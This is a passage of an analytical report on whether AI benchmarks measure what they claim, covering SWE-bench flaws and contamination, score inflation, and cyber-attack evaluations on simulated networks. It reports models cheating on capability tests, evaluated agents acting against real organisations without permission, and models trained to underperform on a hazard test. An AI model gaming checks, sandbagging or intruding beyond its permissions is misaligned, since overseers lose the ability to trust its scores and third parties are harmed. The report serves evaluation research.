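The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the repair. In the calendar example, a hidden test might call the repaired function by the name the original programmer chose, so an equally good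 repair under another name would fail. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other defects.

Those 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI picked the 138 because a strong model kept failing them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on Epoch's runs of the test, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

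The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning included the setting's name and the software version that introduced it, details it could have learned from the published release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Google's model did so for one task given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for leaks. The results establish that the models had been trained on some of the material. It is harder to say how many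 points this added to their scores, because OpenAI does not publish a rate for each model.

Tests that reject correct work push scores down, and exposure pushes them up. Let *f* be the share of tasks with such faulty tests, *q* the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and *e* the share of faulty tasks that it passes because it remembers what the tests want. Its score is then

*s* = (1 − *f*)*q* + *fe*.

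With *f* = 0.164, a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks and remembers nothing scores 75%. If it remembers enough to pass half of the faulty ones, it scores 83%. A perfect programmer who had never seen the material would score 84%. A reader who sees only the 83% therefore cannot tell whether the model is close to perfect or fails one sound task in ten. The formula is simplified, because models sometimes guess an unstated requirement correctly and memory also helps on sound tasks.

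The two faults also make each other worse. A strict test requires details that the description leaves out, and a model can most easily supply them if it has seen the original fix. OpenAI found signs of this, as models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass its underspecified tests. Better tests would therefore have reduced the benefit of exposure, even if the models' training had stayed the same.

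### Passing the tests and doing the job

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and in which it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after auditing Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

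Some of Pro's tests are too strict, like Verified's, but others are too lax and accept an incomplete repair. The agents judged the tests too lax in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6%, even using the agents' lower count of broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore be passing a fair number of them, whether through lax tests, good guesses or memory. Lax marking is also common in other benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, seven of which had flawed tasks. On one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

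Even a sound test can only check behaviour that its author thought of. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automatic scores with the decisions of software maintainers. Four maintainers of three packages reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human repairs that the packages had already adopted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They approved only 68% of the human repairs, so METR divided every approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would therefore count as reaching 50% of the human standard.

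On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' approval rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the automatic tests' pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the repairs that passed the tests. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what models can do, because each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor could normally revise after criticism.

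Bean and colleagues seldom found this kind of comparison with a more realistic setting. But a maintainer's approval measures whether work is useful, which is not quite the same as the autonomy OpenAI needed to measure. Maintainers rejected some repairs for clumsy style, which wouldn't stop a system from acting on its own if the code worked. They rejected others because the fault remained or something else had broken, and those rejections do count against autonomy.

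METR's results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 repairs that the automatic tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly failed valid work in only one task. The sample is small enough to be compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The studies also differ in what they counted, since OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct repair, while METR checked whether the rejected repair was correct, and an unfair test may still reject a bad repair.

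### Three kinds of exposure

Training can expose a model to a test in several ways, which affect its score differently. The model may have seen the items themselves, meaning the fault reports and their repairs. It may have seen near copies, such as a later version of the same code, a blog post about the fault, or a rewording of the problem. Or it may have trained on the test task, meaning material of the same kind as the test that includes none of its items. For the calendar fault, that would be thousands of other faults in other programs, each with tests to satisfy. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) also distinguishes task-level relatedness from leakage of particular items. Usage was looser a few years ago, when *Task Contamination* (2023) applied its title to examples of a task in a model's training data, whether or not they included test items.

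The examples from OpenAI's audit are of verbatim recall, the easiest kind of contamination to demonstrate. Near copies are harder to trace. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work in which models named the file that needed repair, from memory, in up to 76% of SWE-bench cases, against up to 53% for software outside the benchmark. Models can reach the second figure through general familiarity with how programmers name things, so only the difference between the two looks like exposure.

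Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect of familiarity by disguising the code. They reworded the bug report, replaced the names of files and functions with invented ones, reordered the code, and rewrote the lines near the bug without changing what they did. They left the bug in place and used a program to convert each model's repair back so that they could run the original tests on it. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of three models solved.

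| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names replaced | All changes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

Rewording the report made little or no difference, but replacing the names lowered every model's score by at least six points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure. The models also worked longer, mostly on finding their way around the code. On one task, a model took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same repair.

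The disguise could lower scores simply by making the tasks harder. Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 faults that programmers reported after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, but the evidence is rather weak. On the old tasks, the disguise reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

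Some of the lost points may also have reflected real skill. Someone who has worked for years on Django, one of the 12 packages, knows where everything is, and an employer would count this as skill. A model's knowledge of Django's file names is part of the construct if the claim is that it can maintain Django, but irrelevant if the claim is that it can work on code it has never seen. For the latter claim, the disguised score is the better measure. Autonomy, as OpenAI used the term, seems to require the ability to work on unseen code.

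Researchers had already compared old and new questions on easier material. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched the two sets on human solve rate and number of solution steps. Some models scored around ten points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's text tended to drop further, though the correlation was only moderate. Even the models that dropped most could still solve many of the new problems, so exposure to GSM8K explained only part of their scores.

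### Giving every model the same practice

Fresh questions of the same type do not reveal training on the test task, because a model that has practised the type will do well on them too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, dealt with this by adding more of it. They took 56 models whose developers had released them before the usual training to follow instructions, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to early training. They then fitted the equation

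*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power that went into training, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The constant *c* marks the point at which models start to do better than chance, and *α* is the rate at which they improve after it. The quantity of interest is *θ*, the lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power.

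The newer models' lead over the older ones was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and retested it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks as training for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both tests, mainly because the older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as expected if the newer ones had already had similar training.

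Two further experiments support this reading. When the researchers gave the practice to only some of the older models, those models led the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the newer generation's lead. The researchers also tried ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had no lead. These normally use a fill-in method like the one O'Brien and colleagues later used with WMDP. When the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Their advantage came from handling the format, and probably not from remembering answers.

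The GSM8K result can also be interpreted differently, because training on six hundred thousand worked problems may teach a model a good deal of mathematics as well as the habits of the test. Giving two groups of models equal practice can show that they differed in how much practice they had, but not that the practice was worthless. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

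*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses much less teaching material, so its training is less likely to teach substance along with format. The method gives a model one solved example, then has it attempt the benchmark's own questions many times each without the answers. Training rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer to each question. Because the model is given only one correct answer, any improvement should come mostly from abilities it already had. To check that the models were not just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a test and found nearly the same scores on the other half.

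They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small, openly available mathematics model, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, the further-trained versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the original. After all the models received the same treatment, the gap almost disappeared. One version, which had learned from the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so some training adds ability that brief practice cannot bring out. The evidence comes mainly from small models and mathematics.

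These results also suggest that a low score in a dangerous-capability evaluation may not mean the model lacks the ability. Wang and Heckel found that models unfamiliar with a test of clinical decisions scored poorly at first but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after the treatment. Ruling out the ability from the first score would have been the same mistake as ruling it out in the models trained to fail WMDP.

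### When practice is learning

Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not carry over to an unseen test of the same construct. To measure it, a tester needs two tests of equal difficulty and a way to keep one of them out of training. Suppose that a model scores 60% on both. Its developer trains it further, and it then scores 80% on the known test and 68% on the unseen one. The gains are 20 points and 8 points, so

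inflation = 20 − 8 = 12 points,

which is 60% of the gain on the known test. The 8 points are real learning, at least as far as the second test can show.

The calculation uses four scores, each with sampling error. If both tests had 500 questions and the errors were independent, the 12 points would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the unseen test had only 110 questions, like Chen and colleagues' set of fresh faults, the margin would be about 14 points and the inflation could be zero. The tests must also be equally hard to begin with. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% on the fresh faults, but nobody can call the difference of almost 30 points inflation without knowing how hard the fresh faults are.

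The amount of inflation a tester finds also depends on how much the unseen test differs from the original. If both tests are multiple choice, skill at multiple choice counts as learning, but much of that skill counts as inflation if the second test asks for written answers. A parallel test in the same format can therefore reveal only the least controversial part of the inflation. A claim about work outside the test still needs other evidence, such as METR's evidence from maintainers.

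American schools had this problem long before AI developers did. In 1991, the education researcher Daniel Koretz and three colleagues described a large school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Average mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched tests, then recovered over the next few years. But when the researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils, the pupils scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had on it. Pupils had become better at whichever test their teachers were preparing them for, with little sign that they knew more mathematics.

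Koretz and Sheila Barron found a similar pattern in Kentucky in the 1990s. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state's own test, which had consequences for schools, rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years. Kentucky's fourth-graders did not improve at all on a national test that had no such consequences, so nearly the whole gain was inflation in the terms of the worked example.

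Koretz and his colleagues later distinguished kinds of test preparation by how far they make scores misleading. Teaching for longer or more effectively should produce gains that carry over beyond the test, while giving pupils the answers should produce no such gains. Reallocation, their term for moving teaching time from topics with little weight on the test to topics with more, falls between these. Pupils do learn the topics that get more time, but the score misleads readers who take it to represent the whole subject, because pupils may have got worse at the other topics.

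Training on the test task closely resembles reallocation. A developer who trains a model on thousands of small Python repairs, each with automatic tests, teaches it a real skill. The model may learn less about work that has no such tests, such as deciding what to build or noticing that a report describes the wrong problem. A higher score on SWE-bench Verified would then be good evidence of skill at small repairs but would overstate the model's autonomy.

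Messick reached a compatible view in his work on coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Coaching might improve the reasoning that the test is meant to measure, so the higher score is as valid as any other. It might remove anxiety or confusion about the instructions, correcting a score that was too low. Or it might teach tricks for picking the right option, which raises only the score. In 1981, Messick and Ann Jungeblut estimated that average gains much beyond 20 to 30 points on either section, each scored from 200 to 800, would take almost as much teaching time as full-time schooling, so gains of that size would presumably involve a good deal of learning.

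Messick's second case matters most for ruling a capability out. A model that fails because it does not understand how to submit its answer needs coaching before its score can be a valid measure of the capability. A tester who withholds practice to avoid inflating the score makes the test harder for reasons unrelated to the capability. Messick's third case matters for ruling a capability in. A developer who sees a high score on a familiar hazard test should check how the model does on an unfamiliar one before concluding that the model is dangerous.

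### What each remedy catches

The people who train a model cannot detect inflated scores from the measurements that guide the training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that contamination and real improvement both raise those scores, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as results on a version of the test that its makers have withheld. The usual remedies address different kinds of exposure.

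| Remedy | Items themselves | Near copies | Training on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Yes, unless they leak | Yes, if the sources are also private | No |
| Fresh items | Yes, until the next round of training | Mostly | No |
| Marker strings | Only copies that carry the marker | No | No |
| Paraphrase | Partly | No | No |
| Parallel forms | Yes | Yes | Only if the format changes too |
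| Equal practice for all models | No | No | Yes, for comparisons |

Private test items work best when their sources are also private, like the unpublished laboratory protocols behind TroubleshootingBench. A hidden set of questions about famous software would still favour a model that had memorised the software. But keeping test items secret would have prevented METR's study and the experiment with disguised code, and would have hidden WMDP's faults from outsiders.

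Fresh items address the same kinds of exposure without permanent secrecy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives the example of LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources. The protection ends when a newer model trains on material from the same period, so someone has to keep writing new items. Fresh items also exclude most near copies of older material but not all, because a bug reported last month may resemble one from five years ago.

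Benchmark authors put a marker string, a distinctive sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. This depends on developers cooperating and on every copy keeping the string. A marker could not have kept much of the SWE-bench material out of training, because the original bug reports, fixes and release notes predate the benchmark and carry no marker. Developers can search for copies by content instead. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items that looked for identical passages, near duplicates and similar meaning. Only someone who has the training data can run such a search.

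Developers can also drop the items that a model seems to remember. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did this for its headline scores on three versions of SWE-bench when it released Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas*, which introduces its own coding benchmark, compares successful answers with the original human solutions and finds little similarity, which makes word-for-word recall unlikely. However, a model that remembers which file to open and what the tests require could still write the repair in its own way.

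Paraphrase is the weakest remedy on the list for code. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, two of the three models scored exactly the same after the reports were thoroughly reworded. If the tester had stopped there, the result would have looked like proof that exposure did not matter. Scores fell by six points or more only when the names in the code changed as well. Paraphrase helps when a model has memorised a sentence, but not when it remembers the solution and recognises the problem in any wording.

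A model can also be exposed to the answer during the test. A copy of a software project normally comes with a record of every later change, including the human-written fix, and an agent that is free to explore the project can read it. Epoch AI deletes the record of later changes before each run and cuts off network access.

Parallel forms detect the most problems, and they are the only remedy in the table that also measures how much scores are inflated. They take a lot of effort, because the makers have to write a second test, show that it is as hard as the first, and keep it out of training. For a hazard test, they also need a second set of experts who are willing to write sensitive questions. Equal practice takes less effort, but it shows only which of two models would be ahead if both had prepared equally, not whether either can do the work.

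## Cyber evaluations, from knowledge quizzes to simulated networks

Breaking into a computer system, like repairing software, can be done entirely on a computer, so testers can choose how realistic to make their tests. They use multiple-choice quizzes, short practical exercises and simulated company networks to measure the same construct, the ability to attack computer systems. Quizzes cost much less than simulated networks, so it would be convenient if quiz scores predicted performance on the networks.

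### Quizzes and flags

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) collects tests of all three kinds. Its quizzes include SecEval, which has over 2,000 questions, and CyberMetric, which has about 10,000, on subjects such as cryptography and network security. Like the computer-security part of WMDP, the quizzes test whether a model can recognise correct statements and include no hands-on work.

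Capture-the-flag exercises test much of what knowledge quizzes leave out. The organiser plants a weakness in a small program or website and hides a string of characters, called the flag, behind it. Whoever exploits the weakness can read the flag, and a program checks the submitted flag. The model has to try things, read error messages and correct its own mistakes, so the exercise belongs at "shows how" on Miller's scale. Many exercises are public and have published solutions, which exposes them to the same contamination as SWE-bench Verified.

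In an exercise of this kind, the model is given a target and told that it has a vulnerability. A real attacker must work out which of many possible targets is worth trying, and most of them are secure.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much hints help. The researchers tested six agents (language models connected to software tools) on 15 web applications with 110 known weaknesses. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exploited 16.1% of the weaknesses when given only the address of each application, and 33.0% when also told which pages had weaknesses and of what type. Its success rate also fell from 35% for weaknesses two interactions from the starting page to 11% for those six away. A test that takes the model straight to the right page therefore leaves out a large part of the construct.

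The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a suite of 96 such exercises at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

A month later, the suite was close to saturation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt, although AISI estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI had limited the models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments they read and write), which it considers low. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task has to be before they start to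 fail. The exercises can still identify weak models, but they no longer distinguish among the strongest ones.

### A network of 32 steps

To test whether models could combine these skills, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

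In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published further results in July. According to CAISI (2026), the best American models now finish in 6 or 7 out of 10 attempts, and the most capable ones complete 28.5 steps on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished in 1 out of 10 attempts.

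Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be equally good at this test, though the newer one also completed a second network that the older one had failed to complete.

That second network, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation with industrial equipment. The older version of Mythos Preview failed on it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Within weeks, and without Anthropic releasing a new model, the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. It would therefore have been wrong to rule out a capability based on the first result.

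AISI notes that the network in The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks the defensive software that companies often use. Models start with access to the network and are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. CAISI adds that the network contains an intentional attack path, so a solution always exists. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access, and says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. This claim probably meets Kane's standard, because it extends little further than the test.

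The token limit may make the test harder than a real attack. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when models were still making progress. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a determined attacker could afford to let a model continue.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

A model can be good at every step of an attack and still seldom complete it. If it succeeds at each of 32 steps with probability 0.95, and the steps are independent, the probability that it completes all of them is

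0.95³² ≈ 0.19.

Small changes in the success rate at each step also produce large changes in the completion rate. On the same assumptions, a model that completes 30% of its attempts succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time, and one that completes 60% succeeds 98.4% of the time. A test of separate skills could easily miss this improvement of about two percentage points, even though it doubles the completion rate.

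This calculation allows one try at each step, but an agent that notices a failure can try again. If it gets *r* independent tries at each step and each succeeds with probability *p*, it finishes with probability

(1 − (1 − *p*)*ʳ*)³².

An agent with *p* = 0.95 finishes 92% of the time if it gets two tries at each step, compared with 19% if it gets one. With *p* = 0.6 and five tries at each step, an agent still finishes 72% of the time. Noticing and repairing errors can therefore matter more than getting a step right the first time.

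The second formula gives too high an estimate because it treats the attempts as independent. An agent that has misunderstood a system will often make the same mistake again. Liu and colleagues also built eight simulated networks, on which GPT-5.5 achieved 31.7% of its targets in an average attempt. If it had an independent 31.7% chance at every target each time, it would achieve 1 − 0.683³ ≈ 68% of them at least once in three attempts. It actually achieved 43.9%, so it tended to fail at the same targets each time.

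The Last Ones shows signs of the same pattern. A model with a constant 95.3% chance of success at each step would average 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, and would finish about 22% of the time. Opus 4.6 did not finish in any of its ten attempts. This could be bad luck, since a model with that constant chance would fail all ten about 9% of the time, but it is also what one would expect if a few hard steps stop the model almost every time. In the extreme case, a model that always fails one of the 32 steps and always succeeds at the rest would have an average success rate of 97% per step and no chance of finishing.

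Retries cost an attacker little on a network that nobody is watching. Suppose that the clumsy agent, with *p* = 0.6, can try as often as it likes, but each failed try carries a 10% chance that a defender notices and locks it out. Its chance of getting past one step is then

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94,

and its chance of completing all 32 is about 13%. With no defender it would always finish in the end. The 10% is invented, but the example shows why the absence of defenders is the most important of AISI's caveats. A score on an undefended network gives credit for persistence, which may be what gives an attacker away on a defended one.

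Liu and colleagues built some of this pressure into their networks. Of the 156 computers, 113 are decoys that play no part in the attack. Some networks run antivirus software, and in some an AI agent defends the network by reacting to suspicious activity. The models sometimes got past the antivirus software by altering their attack, but they also repeatedly triggered traps and left warnings in the logs, which might have exposed them to a human defender.

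### Whether cheap tests predict expensive ones

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend, since models score 70% to 89% on the quizzes but only 20% to 50% on practical work. This is weak evidence, because test writers choose how hard to make their questions, and a harder quiz would have closed the gap. Comparing models with one another is more informative. The table shows, in percentages, each model's average score on four quizzes and its scores on Cybench, a set of more than 30 capture-the-flag exercises, and on ten small simulated systems.

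| Model | Quizzes | Cybench | Simulated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 79 | 14 | 30 |
| alias1 | 77 | 31 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 28 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72 | 10 | Not reported |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B score about the same on the quizzes, but GPT-5 solved almost three times as many of the exercises. The three models with results in the last column rank in the opposite order on the quizzes. This doesn't show that knowledge is a handicap, since there are only three models and the quiz scores all lie within seven points of each other. But a test on which every model scores about the same cannot predict differences in anything else. Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, made alias0 and alias1, so it has an interest in how they compare with the others, though its models do better on the quizzes and GPT-5 does better on the simulated systems.

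Capture-the-flag exercises and other short practical tasks do better, within limits. Liu and colleagues' six agents rank in almost the same order on the web applications as on the simulated networks when scores are averaged over three attempts, but the gaps between agents differ in size. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.5 percentage points on the web applications but scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.7 on the networks. Using a single attempt on the networks instead of the average would have moved Opus 4.7 from second place to joint fourth. Its network scores exclude 12 attempts that it abandoned for safety reasons.

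The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on tasks of increasing realism. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes work done with OpenAI, gives the following success rates in percent.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94 | 100 |
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85 | 100 |
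| Separate tasks: evasion | 51 | 52 |
| Ten scenarios with many stages | 27 | 59 |
| 226 challenges on real software and devices | 15 | 38 |

Astra did only slightly better than Sol in the first two rows, but it succeeded more than twice as often on the scenarios and the real software. This fits the calculation for chained steps, in which a small gain at each step becomes a large gain over the whole, although the separate tasks are not the actual steps of the scenarios. Evasion results, however, hardly differed. Getting past defences is presumably a large part of attacking a well-defended target, so Astra's advantage against such targets may be smaller than its scenario score suggests.

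AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that short exercises overestimated the abilities of two open-weight models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of the exercises but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the exercises but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the network. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has few networks and many exercises. It also notes that when a model stalls, the record of its progress does not show whether it lacked the skill for that step or failed to keep track of a long task.

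Earlier models often lost track of multi-step tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but cannot put them in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk. This inference is puzzling, because a test that hides a model's failures should make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Simulated networks differ from the exercises in the skills they test, not only in difficulty. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once but achieved no full exploits in 41 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a browser component into control of the target. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average. The Last Ones apparently has a route that doesn't require this skill, so despite its realism it under-represents one part of the construct, though it covers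 others much better than the exercises do.

Human judgements of difficulty are not a reliable guide either. Irregular sorted its 226 challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, and Astra also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Only the results for the top category matched expectations, since neither model solved any of those challenges. AISI likewise warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and find some long ones easy. The 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones therefore indicates how much expert time a model could replace, but not whether the model could do other 20-hour jobs.

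Quiz scores are therefore almost useless for predicting the relative performance of capable models on a simulated network. Short exercises usually rank models roughly correctly until the models can solve nearly all of them, but even before that, the scores do not show how far apart the models are.

### Break-ins outside the test

In 2026, several developers disclosed that models under evaluation had entered the systems of real organisations. An incident at AISI in July did not go as far. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they could do if misused. In the July incident, some agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. The technical report, quoted on Willison's weblog (2026), counts 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two exercises and describes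 the agents' efforts as unsuccessful.

The break-ins are important evidence because nobody had planted a weakness in those systems or promised that a way in existed. In Kane's terms, they support the extrapolation from simulated networks to real ones, and they count against the view that the models' skill depended on the artificial conditions of the test. One real success is also enough to show that a model can sometimes enter a real organisation's systems.

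A success rate is much harder to get from these incidents. Developers disclose the intrusions they discover, but nobody knows how many other systems the models probed and could not enter. AISI's report does include a count of its agents' failures, but this cannot provide a success rate either, because nobody assigned the targets or chose them to represent organisations in general. The incidents also depend on how models tend to behave, in addition to their capabilities. An equally capable model could stay within its instructions and leave no incident to report.

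Simulated networks are least informative about well-defended targets. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported in July that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had fended off an attack by OpenAI's models, though only with real effort. Later reports describe a break-in. Either way, the incident is a better test of defended targets than The Last Ones because people were defending the system. But it involved only one company, and the outcome depended on how well prepared it was. A bank with a large security team could do much better, and a small firm with none would probably do worse.

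Deliberate tests give a little more information. In Irregular's challenges with real software, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But Irregular reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular had also switched off a protective layer in the browser that Astra exploited, so an attacker would need another flaw in ordinary use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that testers add active defenders to their environments. AISI said in April and again in May that it was building such networks, but it lists no post announcing results from them.

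### Closer to the criterion than biology

Cyber tests have a large advantage over the laboratory tests because the criterion they are meant to predict is also work done on a computer. A simulated network can run the same software as a company's network, while a written question about a failed experiment includes none of the experiment's materials. Testers can also repeat cyber tests cheaply. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost less than a thousand dollars, whereas Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks to observe nine completions.

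An agent that attacks a network runs its own commands and receives their output, without relying on a person to carry out its advice as the laboratory trial relied on novices. Its score therefore already includes the performance lost when advice is put into practice.

A program can usually check whether the attack worked, so no expert has to judge whether an answer sounds right. Liu and colleagues place a random string in a database and check whether the agent can report it. They also look for a marker file that the agent must leave on each computer it takes over.

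Such a check confirms the result but not the method. A model might find the flag in a poorly protected file on the testing system, which would raise its score without it using the intended skill. AISI calls this cheating and found attempts at it in every model it examined for such behaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Messick's substantive aspect requires evidence that the candidate used the intended skill, so testers still have to read the record of what the model did. Some shortcuts are hard to classify, because a real attacker would also take the easiest way in.

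Companies regularly hire people to attack their systems, under agreed limits, to find weak points, whereas no one can authorise a trial of a biological weapon. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a modest step in this direction, in which AISI's engineers used models to look for faults in the Institute's own research platform. Finding a fault is easier than exploiting it while someone tries to stop you. An authorised attack on a live network, with its usual defenders on duty, would come closer to the criterion than any test described here, and testers could count failures as well as successes.

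Even that would not reproduce the most serious attacks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that an offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months, compared with 20 hours for The Last Ones. No company would let a tester cause the damage that such an operation is meant to cause.

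## Whether hazard benchmarks measure more than general ability

Testers can't stage the attacks that hazard tests are about, but they can give many models the same set of tests and see which scores correlate. If two tests measure the same construct, their scores should correlate with each other (convergent evidence) and correlate less with scores on tests of other constructs (discriminant evidence). Testers need both kinds of evidence because two quizzes on pipe organs will rank language models in a similar order whether both measure knowledge of organs or both mainly measure general capability.

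Developers already know roughly how capable their models are, so a hazard benchmark that measures only general ability gives them little new information. If a model's score on a biology hazard test can be predicted from its scores in mathematics and history, the test cannot show which of two equally capable models is more dangerous. The score may still be a fair sign of danger, since general ability may be much of what makes a model dangerous, but scores on ordinary tests would be just as good a sign.

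### Four tests and one factor

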